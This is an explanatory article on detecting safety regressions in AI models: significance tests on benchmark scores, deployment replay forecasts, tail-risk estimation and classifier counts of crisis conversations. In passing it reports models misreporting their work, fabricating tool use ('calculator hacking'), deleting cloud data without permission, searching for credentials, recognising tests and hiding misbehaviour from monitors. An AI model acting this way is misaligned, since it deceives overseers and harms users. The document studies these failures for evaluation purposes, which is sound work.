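OpenAI published the following scores for GPT-5.5 and its predecessors on the Production Benchmarks, OpenAI's set of difficult test conversations. Each score is the share of answers that did not break policy.

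| Category | GPT-5.2 Thinking | GPT-5.4 Thinking | GPT-5.5 | Change from GPT-5.4 (points) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Violent wrongdoing | 97.5% | 97.1% | 97.9% | +0.8 |
| Nonviolent wrongdoing | 99.3% | 100% | 99.3% | −0.7 |
| Harassment | 81.0% | 79.0% | 82.2% | +3.2 |
| Extremism | 100% | 100% | 92.5% | −7.5 |
| Hate | 92.7% | 94.3% | 86.8% | −7.5 |
| Self-harm | 96.1% | 98.7% | 95.9% | −2.8 |
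| Violence | 87.7% | 83.1% | 84.6% | +1.5 |
| Sexual content | 94.0% | 93.3% | 92.5% | −0.8 |
| Sexual content involving minors | 94.8% | 96.6% | 94.1% | −2.5 |

OpenAI concluded that GPT-5.5 "performs on par with" GPT-5.4 and said the regressions in most categories were not statistically significant. It did not say which categories were the exceptions, how many cases each category had, or how large a decline the tests could have missed. It explained that the drop in the hate category came from permitted translation requests.

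The self-harm score fell by only 2.8 points, but the failure rate more than tripled, from 1.3% to 4.1%. This decline may well be one of the exceptions. In March, OpenAI called GPT-5.4's gain over GPT-5.2 on self-harm statistically significant. In the April scores, that gain was 2.6 points, slightly smaller than the later loss, though OpenAI may have recalculated GPT-5.2's score in between.

If each case counts once, the rounded scores also put a lower limit on the size of the self-harm set, because every score must be a whole number of cases divided by the total. OpenAI's table gives scores for four models, including 92.6% for GPT-5.1, and the smallest set that fits all four has 458 cases. In a set of that size, GPT-5.4 would have failed 6 cases and GPT-5.5 would have failed 19. If the two models had no failures in common, there would be 19 new failures and 6 fixes, which gives a p-value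 of 0.015. Any shared failures would lower the p-value, and a larger set generally would too.

So the decline was probably statistically significant on its own, though it might not be after a strict correction for testing nine categories. I inferred this from published percentages, and the inference is wrong if OpenAI averaged several runs per case. OpenAI could resolve the question by publishing the number of cases, new failures and fixes for each category.

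### What 53 cases can detect

The extremism scores suggest a much smaller set. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), published for the August update of ChatGPT's models, lists them for six models, with only three values: 94.3%, 92.5% and 90.6%. These match 50, 49 and 48 correct answers out of 53. The smallest set that fits is 53, though 106 also fits. The hate scores in the same table fit a set of 57. OpenAI has not confirmed either size.

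With 53 cases, the smallest decline that is significant under McNemar's test is six new failures and no fixes, a drop of 11 percentage points. An update would have to break about 14.5% of the cases the set represents, and fix none, to have an 80% chance of causing at least six failures in the set. A model could go from never helping an extremist to helping one time in ten, and the test result would more likely than not be non-significant.

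The updated GPT-5.6 Sol had five failures on extremism, compared with three for the model it replaced. OpenAI described the two models as comparable, which it defined as having no statistically significant difference. But the upper end of a rough 95% interval for the increase in failure rate is between 9 and 14 percentage points, depending on how many cases both models failed, so the result is compatible with either no loss or a serious one.

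The same arithmetic applies to GPT-5.5's fall from 100% to 92.5%, if the April set also had 53 cases. GPT-5.4 had no failures, so GPT-5.5's four failures were all new, and the p-value is 0.125. If the set had 106 cases, there would be eight new failures and the p-value would be 0.008. The same percentages can therefore be weak or strong evidence of a regression, depending on the number of cases, which OpenAI did not publish. Even GPT-5.4's perfect score would leave an upper bound of nearly 6% on its failure rate if the set had 53 cases.

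### How developers report declines

The August publication is more specific than the April one in some respects. OpenAI named the comparison model and the categories where Sol differed significantly. Scores fell from 82.7% to 76.5% on gore and from 97.0% to 91.4% on sexual content. OpenAI said it filters graphic erotic content with an additional safeguard outside the model. It also reported that scores fell significantly in simulated self-harm conversations.

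Anthropic tends to describe declines by topic. In its June 2026 document on Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5, it reported some regressions in conversations about suicide and self-harm, and said that changes to the standing instructions on claude.ai, its own chat service, had largely fixed them. Companies that build on the model with other instructions would not automatically get these changes, so they need to compare the versions under their own instructions.

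Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reports slightly fewer harmless answers to single requests, mainly because of requests about illegal substances. In longer conversations, the model did better on biological weapons and worse on surveillance and influence operations. Anthropic's summary calls a slight drop on election integrity "within the margin of error". Like "not significant", that phrase doesn't show how large a real drop could have gone undetected unless the width of the margin is also given.

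OpenAI's November system card for GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol opens by reporting several declines. OpenAI adjusted what both models refuse after it saw regressions in their resistance to jailbreaks, according to Mowshowitz's summary in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026). Both models were also more likely than GPT-6 Astra to leave out known obstacles when reporting on their work.

SecureBio, an outside tester, found another regression in GPT-6.2 Astra before its release. Its *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) includes a benchmark of requests for help with evading biosecurity screening. With OpenAI's external filters turned off, earlier models had refused such requests, but an early variant of GPT-6.2 Astra rarely did. Variants with the full safeguards refused throughout, so the regression was in the model's own behaviour. SecureBio had access from 26 October and reported its preliminary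 findings on 30 October. OpenAI then supplied an updated variant that refused every request.

A collapse of this kind is visible even in a tiny test set. If the old version refuses all ten test requests and the new one refuses only one, the nine new failures and no fixes give a p-value of 0.004. Small specialised tests are therefore worth running on every candidate model, as long as nobody treats a clean result as proof that there was no moderate loss.

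### Small losses that add up

Even a sound comparison with the previous version can miss a gradual decline. Suppose a developer allows each update's failure rate to be up to 0.5 percentage points higher than the last version's. After ten updates, a self-harm failure rate that began at 1.3% could reach 6.3% without any update exceeding the limit.

When each new drug is tested only against the most recently approved one, a series of slightly inferior drugs can all be approved, until the latest is little better than a placebo. Drug researchers call this bio-creep. Feng, Emerson and Simon studied the same problem in updates to medical software, in *Approval policies for modifications to machine learning-based software as a medical device* (2021). They treated the approval of successive updates as a series of hypothesis tests. In their simulations, performance regularly deteriorated under policies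 that did not control the rate of wrong approvals. Policies that controlled it limited the deterioration and still approved most of the useful updates. Feng and colleagues proved these guarantees for a simple setting in which the patients and the source of data stay the same.

A properly run non-inferiority test slows the decline, because an update that is worse by the full margin has only a 2.5% chance of passing. Smaller losses pass more often, however, and can still accumulate. The weaker rule of blocking only significant declines gives much less protection. Suppose a model starts with a 2% failure rate, each of ten updates adds half a percentage point, and the developer compares each version with the last on 1,000 fresh cases per version. The failure rate rises to 7%, but there is roughly a 40% chance that none of the ten comparisons finds a significant decline. A single comparison of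 the last version with the first, on the same number of cases, would almost certainly reveal the change.

Evaluators can keep small losses from accumulating over successive updates by comparing every candidate model with a fixed early version as well as with its immediate predecessor. The margin allowed against the fixed version limits the total loss, however many updates come in between.

In OpenAI's August table, that month's version of Sol looks better, about the same or much worse on sexual content involving minors, depending on which earlier model it is compared with. Sol scored 92.2%, compared with 87.2% for GPT-5.3 Instant, 93.9% for the June update of GPT-5.5 Instant and 99.1% for the May update. OpenAI compared Sol with the June update and found no significant difference. Sol failed 7.8% of the time, compared with 0.9% for the May update, though the May score may be unusually high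 by luck or because that version refused too much.

A developer should therefore choose the fixed version before seeing the candidate's results. A sensible rule is to replace it only when a later release is clearly better on the same slice, so that the standard doesn't fall. Different slices may then have different fixed versions. Because the highest past score may be partly due to luck, the developer should rerun the chosen model on fresh cases and use that result as the baseline.

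Comparisons with an old version also need more cases, because models several generations apart usually disagree more often than consecutive ones. If the disagreement rises from 2% to 4% of cases, the number required by the non-inferiority formula doubles, to about 12,500 for a margin of half a percentage point.

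## Predicting rare failures before release

A frozen reference set can show that a candidate model handles dangerous cases worse than its predecessor, but not how often users will get a bad answer. The developer can estimate that frequency with replay, which involves taking the openings of past real conversations, having the candidate write the next answer, and grading the results.

OpenAI calls its version of this method deployment simulation. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan et al., 2026) explains the procedure and compares its forecasts with how OpenAI's models behaved after release.

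### How replay works

OpenAI draws a uniform random sample of user messages from recent ChatGPT conversations. It keeps each conversation up to and including the sampled message and deletes the rest. The candidate model then writes one new answer, under conditions as close as possible to those of the live service. In preliminary experiments, simulating several turns instead of one did not noticeably improve the estimates.

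Next, an automated audit searches the new answers for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has listed yet. OpenAI adds any important ones to its list and settles on a grader for each item. It uses the share of answers that a grader flags as its forecast for that kind of misbehaviour. If a grader flags 12 of 100,000 replayed answers for hateful content, OpenAI expects the same rate after release.

Once the model is in use, OpenAI runs the same graders on real conversations. It checks whether the list missed anything, whether each rate moved in the predicted direction, and how close the forecast came. A grader that overlooks some bad answers will do so both before and after release, so the forecast and the later measurement can match while both are too low.

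The study used about 1.3 million conversations with four successive models, GPT-5 to GPT-5.4, from August 2025 to March 2026. The forecasts for GPT-5.4 covered 20 behaviours. Eleven were kinds of disallowed content, such as unsafe answers about self-harm, and most of the others were forms of dishonesty. The sample left out temporary chats, business accounts, conversations with attached files, and users who do not let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. Some people may use temporary chats or opt out of data sharing for sensitive conversations, so the measured rates may not apply to them.

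OpenAI registered its first GPT-5.4 forecasts on 6 March 2026, before the release. After making the simulation more realistic, it replaced them on 20 April, after the release. The final forecasts were still blind, because no one on the team looked at the outcomes until the next day. After seeing the outcomes, the team also corrected two errors in the figures for the rival methods, and both corrections made replay look less impressive.

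### How accurate the forecasts were

The main baseline for replay was the set of difficult conversations that OpenAI uses in its system cards. Across three releases, both methods produced predictions for 13 cases in which the real rate of some kind of disallowed content changed at least 1.5-fold. Replay correctly predicted the direction of the change in 12 of them (92%), compared with 7 (54%) for the difficult conversations.

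Those percentages rest on little evidence, because the two methods differed in only five instances. All five favoured replay, but five is too few for a significant result under McNemar's test. Three of them concerned extremism, where the difficult conversations had drawn no bad answers from any of the models and so could not predict a change. When Williams and colleagues included behaviours that the difficult conversations do not cover, replay's success rate for changes of this size was 84%.

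The table shows some of the GPT-5.4 results, as rates per 100,000 answers.

| Behaviour | GPT-5.2, actual | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, actual |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Emotional reliance | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |
| Mental health | 3.5 | 3.1 | 5.2 |
| Self-harm | 5.1 | 5.5 | 3.7 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| False statements about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
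| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

Replay correctly predicted that false statements about tools would triple. It also predicted that hateful content would rise, but underestimated the increase. It forecast a slight fall in answers that encourage emotional reliance, but the rate rose 2.5-fold. This miss does not count against the 92%, because the difficult conversations supplied no forecast for emotional reliance. The rates for mental health and self-harm are so low that chance affects them considerably. At 4 per 100,000, a replay of 200,000 answers would contain about eight bad ones.

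The largest error was for calculator hacking, in which a model uses its web browser to do arithmetic while behaving as if it had searched for something. The real rate was 21 times the forecast.

Replay also failed to beat the simplest forecast, which is that every rate will stay the same. It was closer for 11 of the 20 behaviours, but its average score was slightly worse (p = 0.66). Replay was closer for eight of the 11 behaviours whose rates changed at least 1.5-fold, and for three of the nine steadier ones. This split is of limited help because a developer does not know beforehand which rates will change. However, a forecast of no change can never give a warning, so replay can be useful even if it is no more accurate on average.

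The average score also says little about rare harms. For each behaviour, OpenAI calculated

−[K ln p + (N − K) ln(1 − p)] / N,

where p is the forecast rate, N the number of real answers checked, and K the number flagged. A lower score is better. Errors on common behaviours move this score most. Replay's poor forecast for fabricated facts cost it more than its entire deficit, and without that one behaviour it would have come out ahead. On the 11 kinds of disallowed content alone, the two methods were almost level.

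There is even less evidence on new kinds of failure. The only new misaligned behaviour that OpenAI knew of in these releases was calculator hacking, which first appeared in GPT-5.1. When OpenAI later ran its audit on a simulated release of that model, the audit detected the behaviour. For GPT-5.4, an audit of about 700,000 real conversations found no new misaligned behaviour. Williams and colleagues conclude that this rules out new misaligned behaviours more common than about 3 in 100,000, assuming that the audit detects any that occurs at least ten times. The audit's one success is weak support for that assumption, because calculator hacking was fairly common.

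### Where the errors come from

A forecast can be wrong because the test environment differs from the live service, or because people send the new model different messages. To separate these causes, OpenAI replayed GPT-5.4 on the openings of GPT-5.4's own conversations. The model and messages matched real use, so any remaining gap had to come from the environment. The difference between GPT-5.4's results on its own openings and on GPT-5.2's measured the effect of the change in messages.

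The environment caused most of the largest errors. With a perfect environment, the worst forecast would have been off by a factor of about 2.5. Williams and colleagues suspect the main cause was a difference between the software used to generate answers in the test environment and the software used in the live service. OpenAI has since fixed this. The two kinds of error can also cancel out, so an accurate forecast may be partly due to luck.

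A developer can check the environment before release by replaying the current model on its own conversations, since the rates of its behaviours in real use are already known. If some behaviour occurs 2 times per 100,000 in the replay but 11 times per 100,000 in real use, the developer has little reason to trust the forecast of that behaviour for the candidate model.

The effect of traffic is harder to check in advance. Rates often varied more from week to week under one model than between models, although OpenAI also changed its standing instructions during those weeks. Sampling openings from only the most recent traffic would probably have given better forecasts than sampling from longer periods, as OpenAI did.

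Tests can be less realistic if the aim is only to find faults. The digital bank Nubank tests its customer-service agents on simulated conversations before customers use the agents. *Screen Before You Serve* (2026) describes this testing as a screen that does not try to reproduce live use exactly. A batch of 100 conversations takes under ten minutes. The screen caught failed tool calls and a server setup that lacked the component for reading the agent's tool requests.

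### When a model recognises a test

A model that realises it is being tested may behave better than it would with a real user. Williams and colleagues looked for signs of this in GPT-5.2. They had separate copies of the model judge whether a conversation was a test, and checked the model's written reasoning for mentions of an alignment test or thoughts about grading or oversight.

| Sign of test recognition | Real use | Replay | Conventional tests |
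| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Judged to be a test | 5.4% | 5.1% | 98.9% to 100% |
| Reasoning mentions an alignment test | 0.018% | 0.007% | 0% to 26.8% |
| Reasoning about grading or oversight | 0.12% | 0.076% | 0.84% to 76.0% |

Replay looks much more like real use than the conventional tests do. But those tests were exam questions, programming tasks and staged scenarios, and the judge mostly relied on obvious clues, such as an exam-style format, to identify them. The tests did not include OpenAI's difficult conversations about self-harm and similar topics, which come from real traffic and are probably harder to recognise as tests.

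Agents are harder to simulate realistically because they may call hundreds of tools and change files. Giving an unreleased model real tools could cause the damage the developer wants to predict, so OpenAI has another language model invent the tools' responses. In an experiment with employees' programming tasks, a judge saw a real and a simulated continuation and had to pick the real one. At first, the judge chose the simulated one 11.6% of the time. This rose to 49.5%, close to the 50% expected from guessing, when the simulator had access to the original conversation, the code as it stood at the time, past tool responses and read-only versions of network services.

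To test GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI replayed 54,218 tasks that its employees had given Codex, its programming tool, using both Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol. A monitor flagged severe misbehaviour, such as deleting cloud data without permission, 34 times for Astra and 73 times for Sol. Even if no task was flagged for both models, a split this uneven would occur by chance only about once in 5,000 comparisons. The monitor flagged milder misbehaviour in 13.6% of tasks for Astra and 19.5% for Sol, but it flagged Astra more often than Sol for searching for credentials.

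This replay was less convincing to the models than the ChatGPT replay. Astra's reasoning showed awareness of being tested in 9.6% of tasks, compared with 2.8% for Sol and 0.76% in the original traffic, and a judge mistook the simulated version for the real one 42.6% of the time. In tasks where neither model voiced such awareness, Astra still had about 57% fewer severe flags. The monitor also relies on the models' written reasoning, and according to the same system card, Astra's is less likely than Sol's to reveal misbehaviour, so the true improvement may be smaller.

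### Replay without private data

Outside testers have no access to a company's conversations, but they can replay public ones. Williams and colleagues tried this with 100,000 WildChat conversations from 2023 and 2024. The resulting forecasts were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for forecasts based on recent private data. The WildChat forecasts were right about which of two models was better 63.9% of the time, against 50% for guessing.

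Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, found that prediction errors were about 37 times as large for six behaviours linked to tools and longer tasks as for the rest. Old chats contain little of this kind of work. About two thirds of the sampled WildChat conversations had no more than two user messages, which makes the dataset a poor source for failures that develop slowly. Hiding the models' reasoning from the grader, as an outside tester usually must, raised the average error for misaligned behaviours only from 3.6-fold to 4.0-fold.

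Sheahan and Carroll also used WildChat to rank models from four companies by how often a grader found anything wrong. Eleven of these models also appear in published results from Petri, an Anthropic tool that stages high-stakes scenarios, and they ranked in nearly the same order in both. Sheahan and Carroll suggest that this is because common, minor failures largely determine Petri's total scores as well. A less cautious explanation is that ordinary chats reveal how a model behaves when the stakes are high.

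### Failures too rare for replay

A failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations has about a 10% chance of appearing in a replay of 1 million. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) puts the practical limit at behaviours that occur about once in 200,000 messages.

Failures in crisis conversations can fall below that limit. If 0.05% of messages show signs of suicidal thinking and the model answers 1% of those badly, such a failure occurs once in 200,000 messages. A replay of 1 million messages would contain about 500 crisis messages and five bad answers. Detecting a rise from 1% to 2% takes roughly 2,300 crisis messages, so a random sample would need about 4.6 million messages to include enough of them.

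### Oversampling risky messages

Williams and colleagues suggest sampling risky conversations more heavily and then correcting for it. Statisticians call this importance sampling. The estimate of the overall failure rate is

(1/n) Σ wᵢyᵢ, with wᵢ = P(xᵢ) / Q(xᵢ).

Here yᵢ is 1 if the answer to message xᵢ is bad and 0 otherwise. P(xᵢ) is the probability of drawing that message from ordinary traffic, and Q(xᵢ) is the probability of drawing it in the test. If the developer makes a message 500 times as likely to appear in the test, it counts for 1/500 as much.

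Suppose a classifier flags 0.1% of all messages as a possible crisis, and the candidate answers 1% of the flagged messages badly. A random sample of 20,000 messages would contain about 20 flagged ones and most likely no bad answers. The developer instead tests 10,000 flagged and 10,000 unflagged messages. Each flagged message has a weight of 0.001/0.5 = 0.002, and each unflagged one has a weight of 0.999/0.5 = 1.998. If 100 flagged messages and no unflagged ones get bad answers, the estimate is

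100 × 0.002 / 20,000 = 0.00001,

or 1 in 100,000. A random sample would need about 10 million messages to produce as many failures.

The accuracy of the estimate depends on the classifier. Suppose the candidate also fails on 1 in 100,000 unflagged messages, perhaps because some people describe a crisis in words the classifier does not recognise. The true overall rate is then 2 in 100,000. But there is a 90% chance that the 10,000 unflagged messages contain none of these failures. The estimate then stays near 1 in 100,000, and its calculated margin of error does not reflect the missed failures. If the messages do contain one, its large weight raises the estimate to 11 in 100,000, more than five times the true rate. The average over many repetitions would be right, but the developer runs the test once and will usually get a figure that is too low.

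An estimate based only on flagged messages would miss failures on other messages, however large the sample, so every message that can cause a failure needs some chance of being selected. Picking risky messages in several ways, for example by topic, conversation length and user complaints, leaves a developer less exposed to the blind spots of any one classifier.

### Rare answers to a single message

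A language model can refuse a request many times and then comply. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) tested five small open models on 313 harmful requests. Llama 3.1 8B complied with 1.6% of the requests when it gave only its most likely answer. When it gave 10,000 randomly sampled answers to each request, it complied at least once with 74.0% of the requests.

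To measure such small probabilities with fewer answers, Angell and colleagues applied importance sampling to the answers. They made an unsafe copy of each model by adding a fixed pattern to its internal activity that makes it more likely to comply. They then sampled answers from the copy and weighted each harmful one by the original's probability of giving it divided by the copy's. The results generally matched those of brute-force sampling but required 10 to 20 times fewer answers. About 500 answers were enough to estimate a probability near 1 in 10,000.

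The unsafe copy has to stay close to the original, because the estimate becomes unreliable if the copy gives harmful answers that the original would almost never give. Angell and colleagues therefore mixed some of the original's behaviour back into the copy, which also ensures that the copy can produce any answer the original can. The method requires access to the model's parameters, so it suits developers better than outside testers.

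Estimating the probability of a bad answer in each case could make a frozen reference set far more sensitive. If an update raises that probability from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100, both versions will almost certainly pass a single run, although the risk has risen a hundredfold. Testing only one wording of each case is not enough, however. When Angell and colleagues had a model rephrase each request 25 times, without trying to trick the model being tested, the probability of a harmful answer often changed by several orders of magnitude. For one abusive request to the model Phi-4, it rose from about 5 in a trillion to 1.5 in 1,000.

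*Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) estimates the probability of rare behaviour in stages, using only the model's answers. The method starts with random prompts, keeps those with the worst results, generates variations that are at least as bad, and repeats this with a stricter threshold. The overall probability is the product of the shares that pass each threshold. For example, if 10% of prompts pass the threshold at each of three stages and 20% of the last group produce the target behaviour, the probability is 0.1³ × 0.2, or 1 in 5,000.

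Eshra and colleagues used the method to find excessively long answers from 12 models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, with as few as 200 evaluations. The prompts were strings of word fragments that a program built from random numbers. They caution that the resulting probabilities do not estimate how often users will see the behaviour. The probabilities are better suited to comparing two versions of a model under identical conditions.

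### Extrapolating from the worst cases

A developer can also use the worst queries in a test to estimate how bad the worst query will be in a much larger deployment. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) starts from the elicitation probability, which is the chance that a single answer to a particular query will show the unwanted behaviour. Some queries are more likely than others to produce a bad answer, even if none does in the test.

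Let Q(n) be the elicitation probability that one query in n reaches or exceeds. This is roughly what a developer can expect from the worst of n queries. Jones and colleagues convert each elicitation probability p into a score,

ψ = −ln(−ln p),

and assume that, for the highest scores, the share S(ψ) of queries that score above ψ follows

ln S(ψ) = aψ + b,

where a is negative. They fit this line to the ten highest scores in the test and extend it. Setting S to 1/n and solving for the probability gives

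−ln Q(n) = C × n^(1/a), with C = e^(b/a).

Each tenfold increase in the number of queries therefore multiplies −ln Q by the same factor, which is less than 1.

Suppose the top 1% of test queries have elicitation probabilities of at least 1 in a million, and the top 0.1% have probabilities of at least 1 in 10,000. If Q is the minimum probability in each group, −ln Q is 13.8 for the top 1% and 9.2 for the top 0.1%, so each tenfold reduction in the fraction of queries multiplies −ln Q by two thirds.

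| Queries (n) | −ln Q(n) | Q(n) | Source |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 100 | 13.8 | 0.0001% | Test |
| 1,000 | 9.2 | 0.01% | Test |
| 10,000 | 6.1 | 0.2% | Forecast |
| 100,000 | 4.1 | 1.7% | Forecast |

The worst of 100,000 queries would produce a bad answer about once in 60 tries. The developer would most likely have seen no failures in a test of 1,000 queries with one answer each. The double logarithm keeps the forecast below 100%, whereas continuing the hundredfold rise between the first two rows would give 1% for 10,000 queries and an implausible 100% for 100,000.

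A deployment can also be risky even if no single query is especially likely to fail. If each of a million queries has a one-in-a-million chance of failing, the chance of at least one failure is 63%.

Jones and colleagues tested the method on model-written requests for dangerous chemical and biological information. They used 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the worst result among 10,000 to 90,000 queries. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, but the average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude (a factor of about 50), so some were far off. The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fits a bell curve to all the scores.

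Most of these experiments measured the probability of one specific harmful sentence, which takes little compute but misses every other way of giving the same information. In a smaller experiment with Claude 3.5 Haiku, Jones and colleagues sampled whole answers and checked them for a key term. The average error in that experiment was only 0.17 orders of magnitude, or about 1.5-fold. In all the tests, the researchers assumed that the larger deployment would contain the same mix of queries as the evaluation.

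The method did worse in a later test. Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, applied the method to WildChat messages marked as toxic and measured the probability that a model's reply would begin with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models, which ranged from 270 million to 32 billion parameters. In one example, chosen to show a large error, a forecast made from 250 messages was 1.8 orders of magnitude too low for the worst of 2,050 others.

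Schwarzer and Niekum show mathematically how the forecast can be wrong. Random variation in the highest test scores tends to make it too high. If the tail of the scores is not straight, the forecast can be too high or too low. But if the deployment contains a rare, risky kind of message that is missing from the test, the line describes only the other messages and the forecast can be far too low. For example, if crisis messages make up 0.05% of traffic, there is a 61% chance that a random sample of 1,000 messages contains none, and extrapolating from messages about recipes and homework gives no information about them.

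Angell and colleagues had more success, but with an easier task. They used 30% of 7,725 reworded requests to reliably predict the worst case among the other 70%. The larger group was only about twice the size of the smaller one, and the random split would usually have put rewordings of the same request in both.

Schwarzer and Niekum propose training the model so that its worst cases become easier to forecast. In their two main experiments, this reduced the squared error of the forecast by factors of about 60 and 14. However, a model can also become more predictable by becoming more dangerous. When they left out a safeguard against this in an experiment where the model had to protect a password, the forecasts improved, but the highest probability of a leak rose from about 11% to over 50%. They have tested the training only on models with up to 8 billion parameters.

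A simpler precaution for an ordinary developer is to fit a separate line for each dangerous slice, using enough cases to include its less common forms. A forecast of 1.7% for the worst self-harm query in 100,000 is a good reason to look for that query before release. A very low forecast is weaker evidence, because the method also produces one when the test includes none of the dangerous messages.

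## Counting rare failures in live traffic

Even with a good forecast, a developer has to count failures in real conversations to learn how often a new version fails people in crisis. A classifier first picks out the rare conversations with people in crisis, then a grader judges the model's answers in them, and both make mistakes. When these conversations are rare enough, a tiny change in the classifier's error rate can look like a large change in how many users are in crisis.

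### How common crisis conversations are

In October 2025, OpenAI published estimates for three kinds of conversation on ChatGPT.

| Possible sign | Share of weekly users | Share of messages |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Suicidal thinking or planning | 0.15% | 0.05% |
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% |

By September 2026 ChatGPT had more than one billion weekly users, according to OpenAI's *Introducing MentalHealthBench* (2026). If 0.15% of users still show signs of suicidal planning or intent each week, that is about 1.5 million people.

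One person can show several signs, so adding up the rows would count some people more than once. The two figures for suicide also use different definitions. The share of users covers only explicit signs of planning or intent, while the share of messages includes implicit signs and suicidal thoughts.

OpenAI warns that small differences in measurement can change these numbers a lot, because the conversations are rare. It compares the problem to screening for a disease that affects one person in 10,000, where even a very accurate test may flag more healthy people than sick ones.

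### Why most flags are wrong

Suppose a classifier flags 90% of crisis messages (its sensitivity) and leaves 99.9% of other messages unflagged (its specificity). Both figures are invented. If 0.05% of messages come from people in crisis, a million messages include 500 crisis messages, and the classifier flags 450 of them. It also wrongly flags about 1,000 of the other 999,500, so only 31% of its flags are right.

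The table shows what happens when one thing changes at a time.

| Situation | Flags per million messages | Flags that are right |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Starting point | 1,450 | 31% |
| Crisis messages double | 1,899 (+31%) | 47% |
| Specificity slips to 99.85% | 1,949 (+34%) | 23% |
| Crisis messages halve | 1,225 (−16%) | 18% |
| Sensitivity halves to 45% | 1,225 (−16%) | 18% |

A developer who tracks only the number of flags can't tell a doubling of crisis messages from a drop of 0.05 percentage points in the classifier's specificity. Reading 200 of the flagged messages would distinguish the two, since about 94 would be real crisis messages in the first case and 46 in the second. But the last two rows look the same even to someone who reads the flagged messages. The developer can find out whether fewer people are in crisis or the classifier has started to miss half of the crisis messages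 only by reading unflagged messages.

Counting people requires a classifier with an even lower false-positive rate than counting messages does. If someone sends 50 ordinary messages in a week and the classifier wrongly flags 0.1% of such messages, that person has about a 5% chance of at least one false flag, assuming the errors are independent. That chance is more than 30 times the 0.15% share of users OpenAI estimates to be at risk.

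### Correcting the count

A developer who knows the classifier's error rates can correct for them with a formula that Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published in 1978:

prevalence = (q + Sp − 1) / (Se + Sp − 1),

where q is the share of messages that the classifier flags, Se its sensitivity and Sp its specificity. The top line subtracts the false flags the developer should expect, and the bottom line scales the result up for missed cases. In the example, this gives (0.00145 − 0.001) / 0.899, or 0.05%, which is correct.

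The estimate is accurate only if the developer knows the specificity almost exactly. If the specificity has fallen to 99.85% but the developer still enters 99.9%, the estimate is 0.106%, about twice the true figure. If the specificity is 99.9% but the developer enters 99.85%, the estimate is negative. Testing the classifier on 10,000 messages known to be ordinary would produce about ten false flags. That result would be consistent with a false-flag rate between 0.05% and 0.18%, which is far too wide a range for this purpose.

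It is usually safer to have people label live messages directly. They read one random sample of flagged messages and another of unflagged ones, and the developer calculates

prevalence = q × (share of flags that are right) + (1 − q) × (share of unflagged messages that are misses).

The second sample takes more work to review. In the example, the classifier misses 50 crisis messages in a million, or about one in 20,000 unflagged messages. If reviewers read 20,000 unflagged messages and find no misses, then by the rule of three the miss rate could still be as high as 0.015%. That is about 150 missed messages for every 450 found, which would put the classifier's sensitivity at only 75%. Reviewers can find misses faster by reading more of the messages that the classifier almost flagged, or that a second classifier did flag, and giving each of these a smaller weight in the estimate, as in importance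 sampling.

The developer should also regularly run the classifier on a fixed set of labelled messages. If the results change, the classifier has changed, perhaps because someone updated the model behind it. If the results stay the same while false flags become more common in fresh samples, the traffic has changed. For example, a popular television drama about suicide could prompt many messages that only resemble a crisis.

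A fixed test set of ordinary size won't reveal a small drop in a classifier's specificity, because going from 99.9% to 99.85% adds only five false flags per 10,000 ordinary messages. Before replacing a classifier, a developer can run the old and new ones on the same million live messages and have people read only the messages that the two classify differently. Without some overlap like this, rates from before and after a change of method can't be compared. In July 2026, OpenAI said it could not fairly check its earlier forecasts for GPT-5.5 against live rates because it had changed its simulation pipeline so much since making them.

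### Judging the answers

The grader in the second stage also makes mistakes, and like the clinicians' errors, these make an increase in bad answers look smaller than it is. The Rogan-Gladen formula can correct for this too, and it works better here because a larger share of the graded answers are bad.

Mistakes from the first stage carry over into the second. If the model answers 5% of crisis messages badly, the 1,450 flagged messages contain about 22 bad answers, or 1.6%, assuming the answers to wrongly flagged messages are all fine. If specificity then drops to 99.85%, there are 1,949 flagged messages with the same number of bad answers, and the rate falls to 1.2%. The model appears to have improved by a quarter although its answers are the same. To avoid this, the developer should calculate the failure rate only over messages that reviewers have confirmed as real crises.

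A worse problem arises if the classifier and the model have the same blind spots. If neither recognises a veiled reference to suicide, the model will probably answer badly and the classifier probably won't count that answer. In August 2026, Transluce, an independent evaluator, published results from over 50,000 simulated conversations between users in crisis and 77 versions of leading AI models. Newer models responded much better than older ones to obvious crises but still sometimes struggled with less clear cases, such as fiction and roleplay about suicide. Classifiers are likely to find these cases hard too, so live counts may be most reliable for the conversations that models already handle well.

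A classifier that reads one message at a time would miss many cases where the risk only becomes clear from several messages together. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) explains that a request can look ordinary until someone reads it alongside earlier signs of distress, which may be in a different conversation. OpenAI therefore has a separate model write short notes about serious safety concerns, which ChatGPT can use for a limited time. In difficult test scenarios about suicide and self-harm, OpenAI's updates improved safe responses by 50% when the risk emerged within one long conversation. When it emerged across several conversations, safe responses from GPT-5.5 Instant improved by 39%.

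### What the count leaves out

Even a perfect count would measure bad answers, not harm to users. If OpenAI's policy were wrong about which answers help a suicidal person, the rate of answers counted as bad could fall while more people came to harm after closing the chat, and nothing in the conversations would show it.

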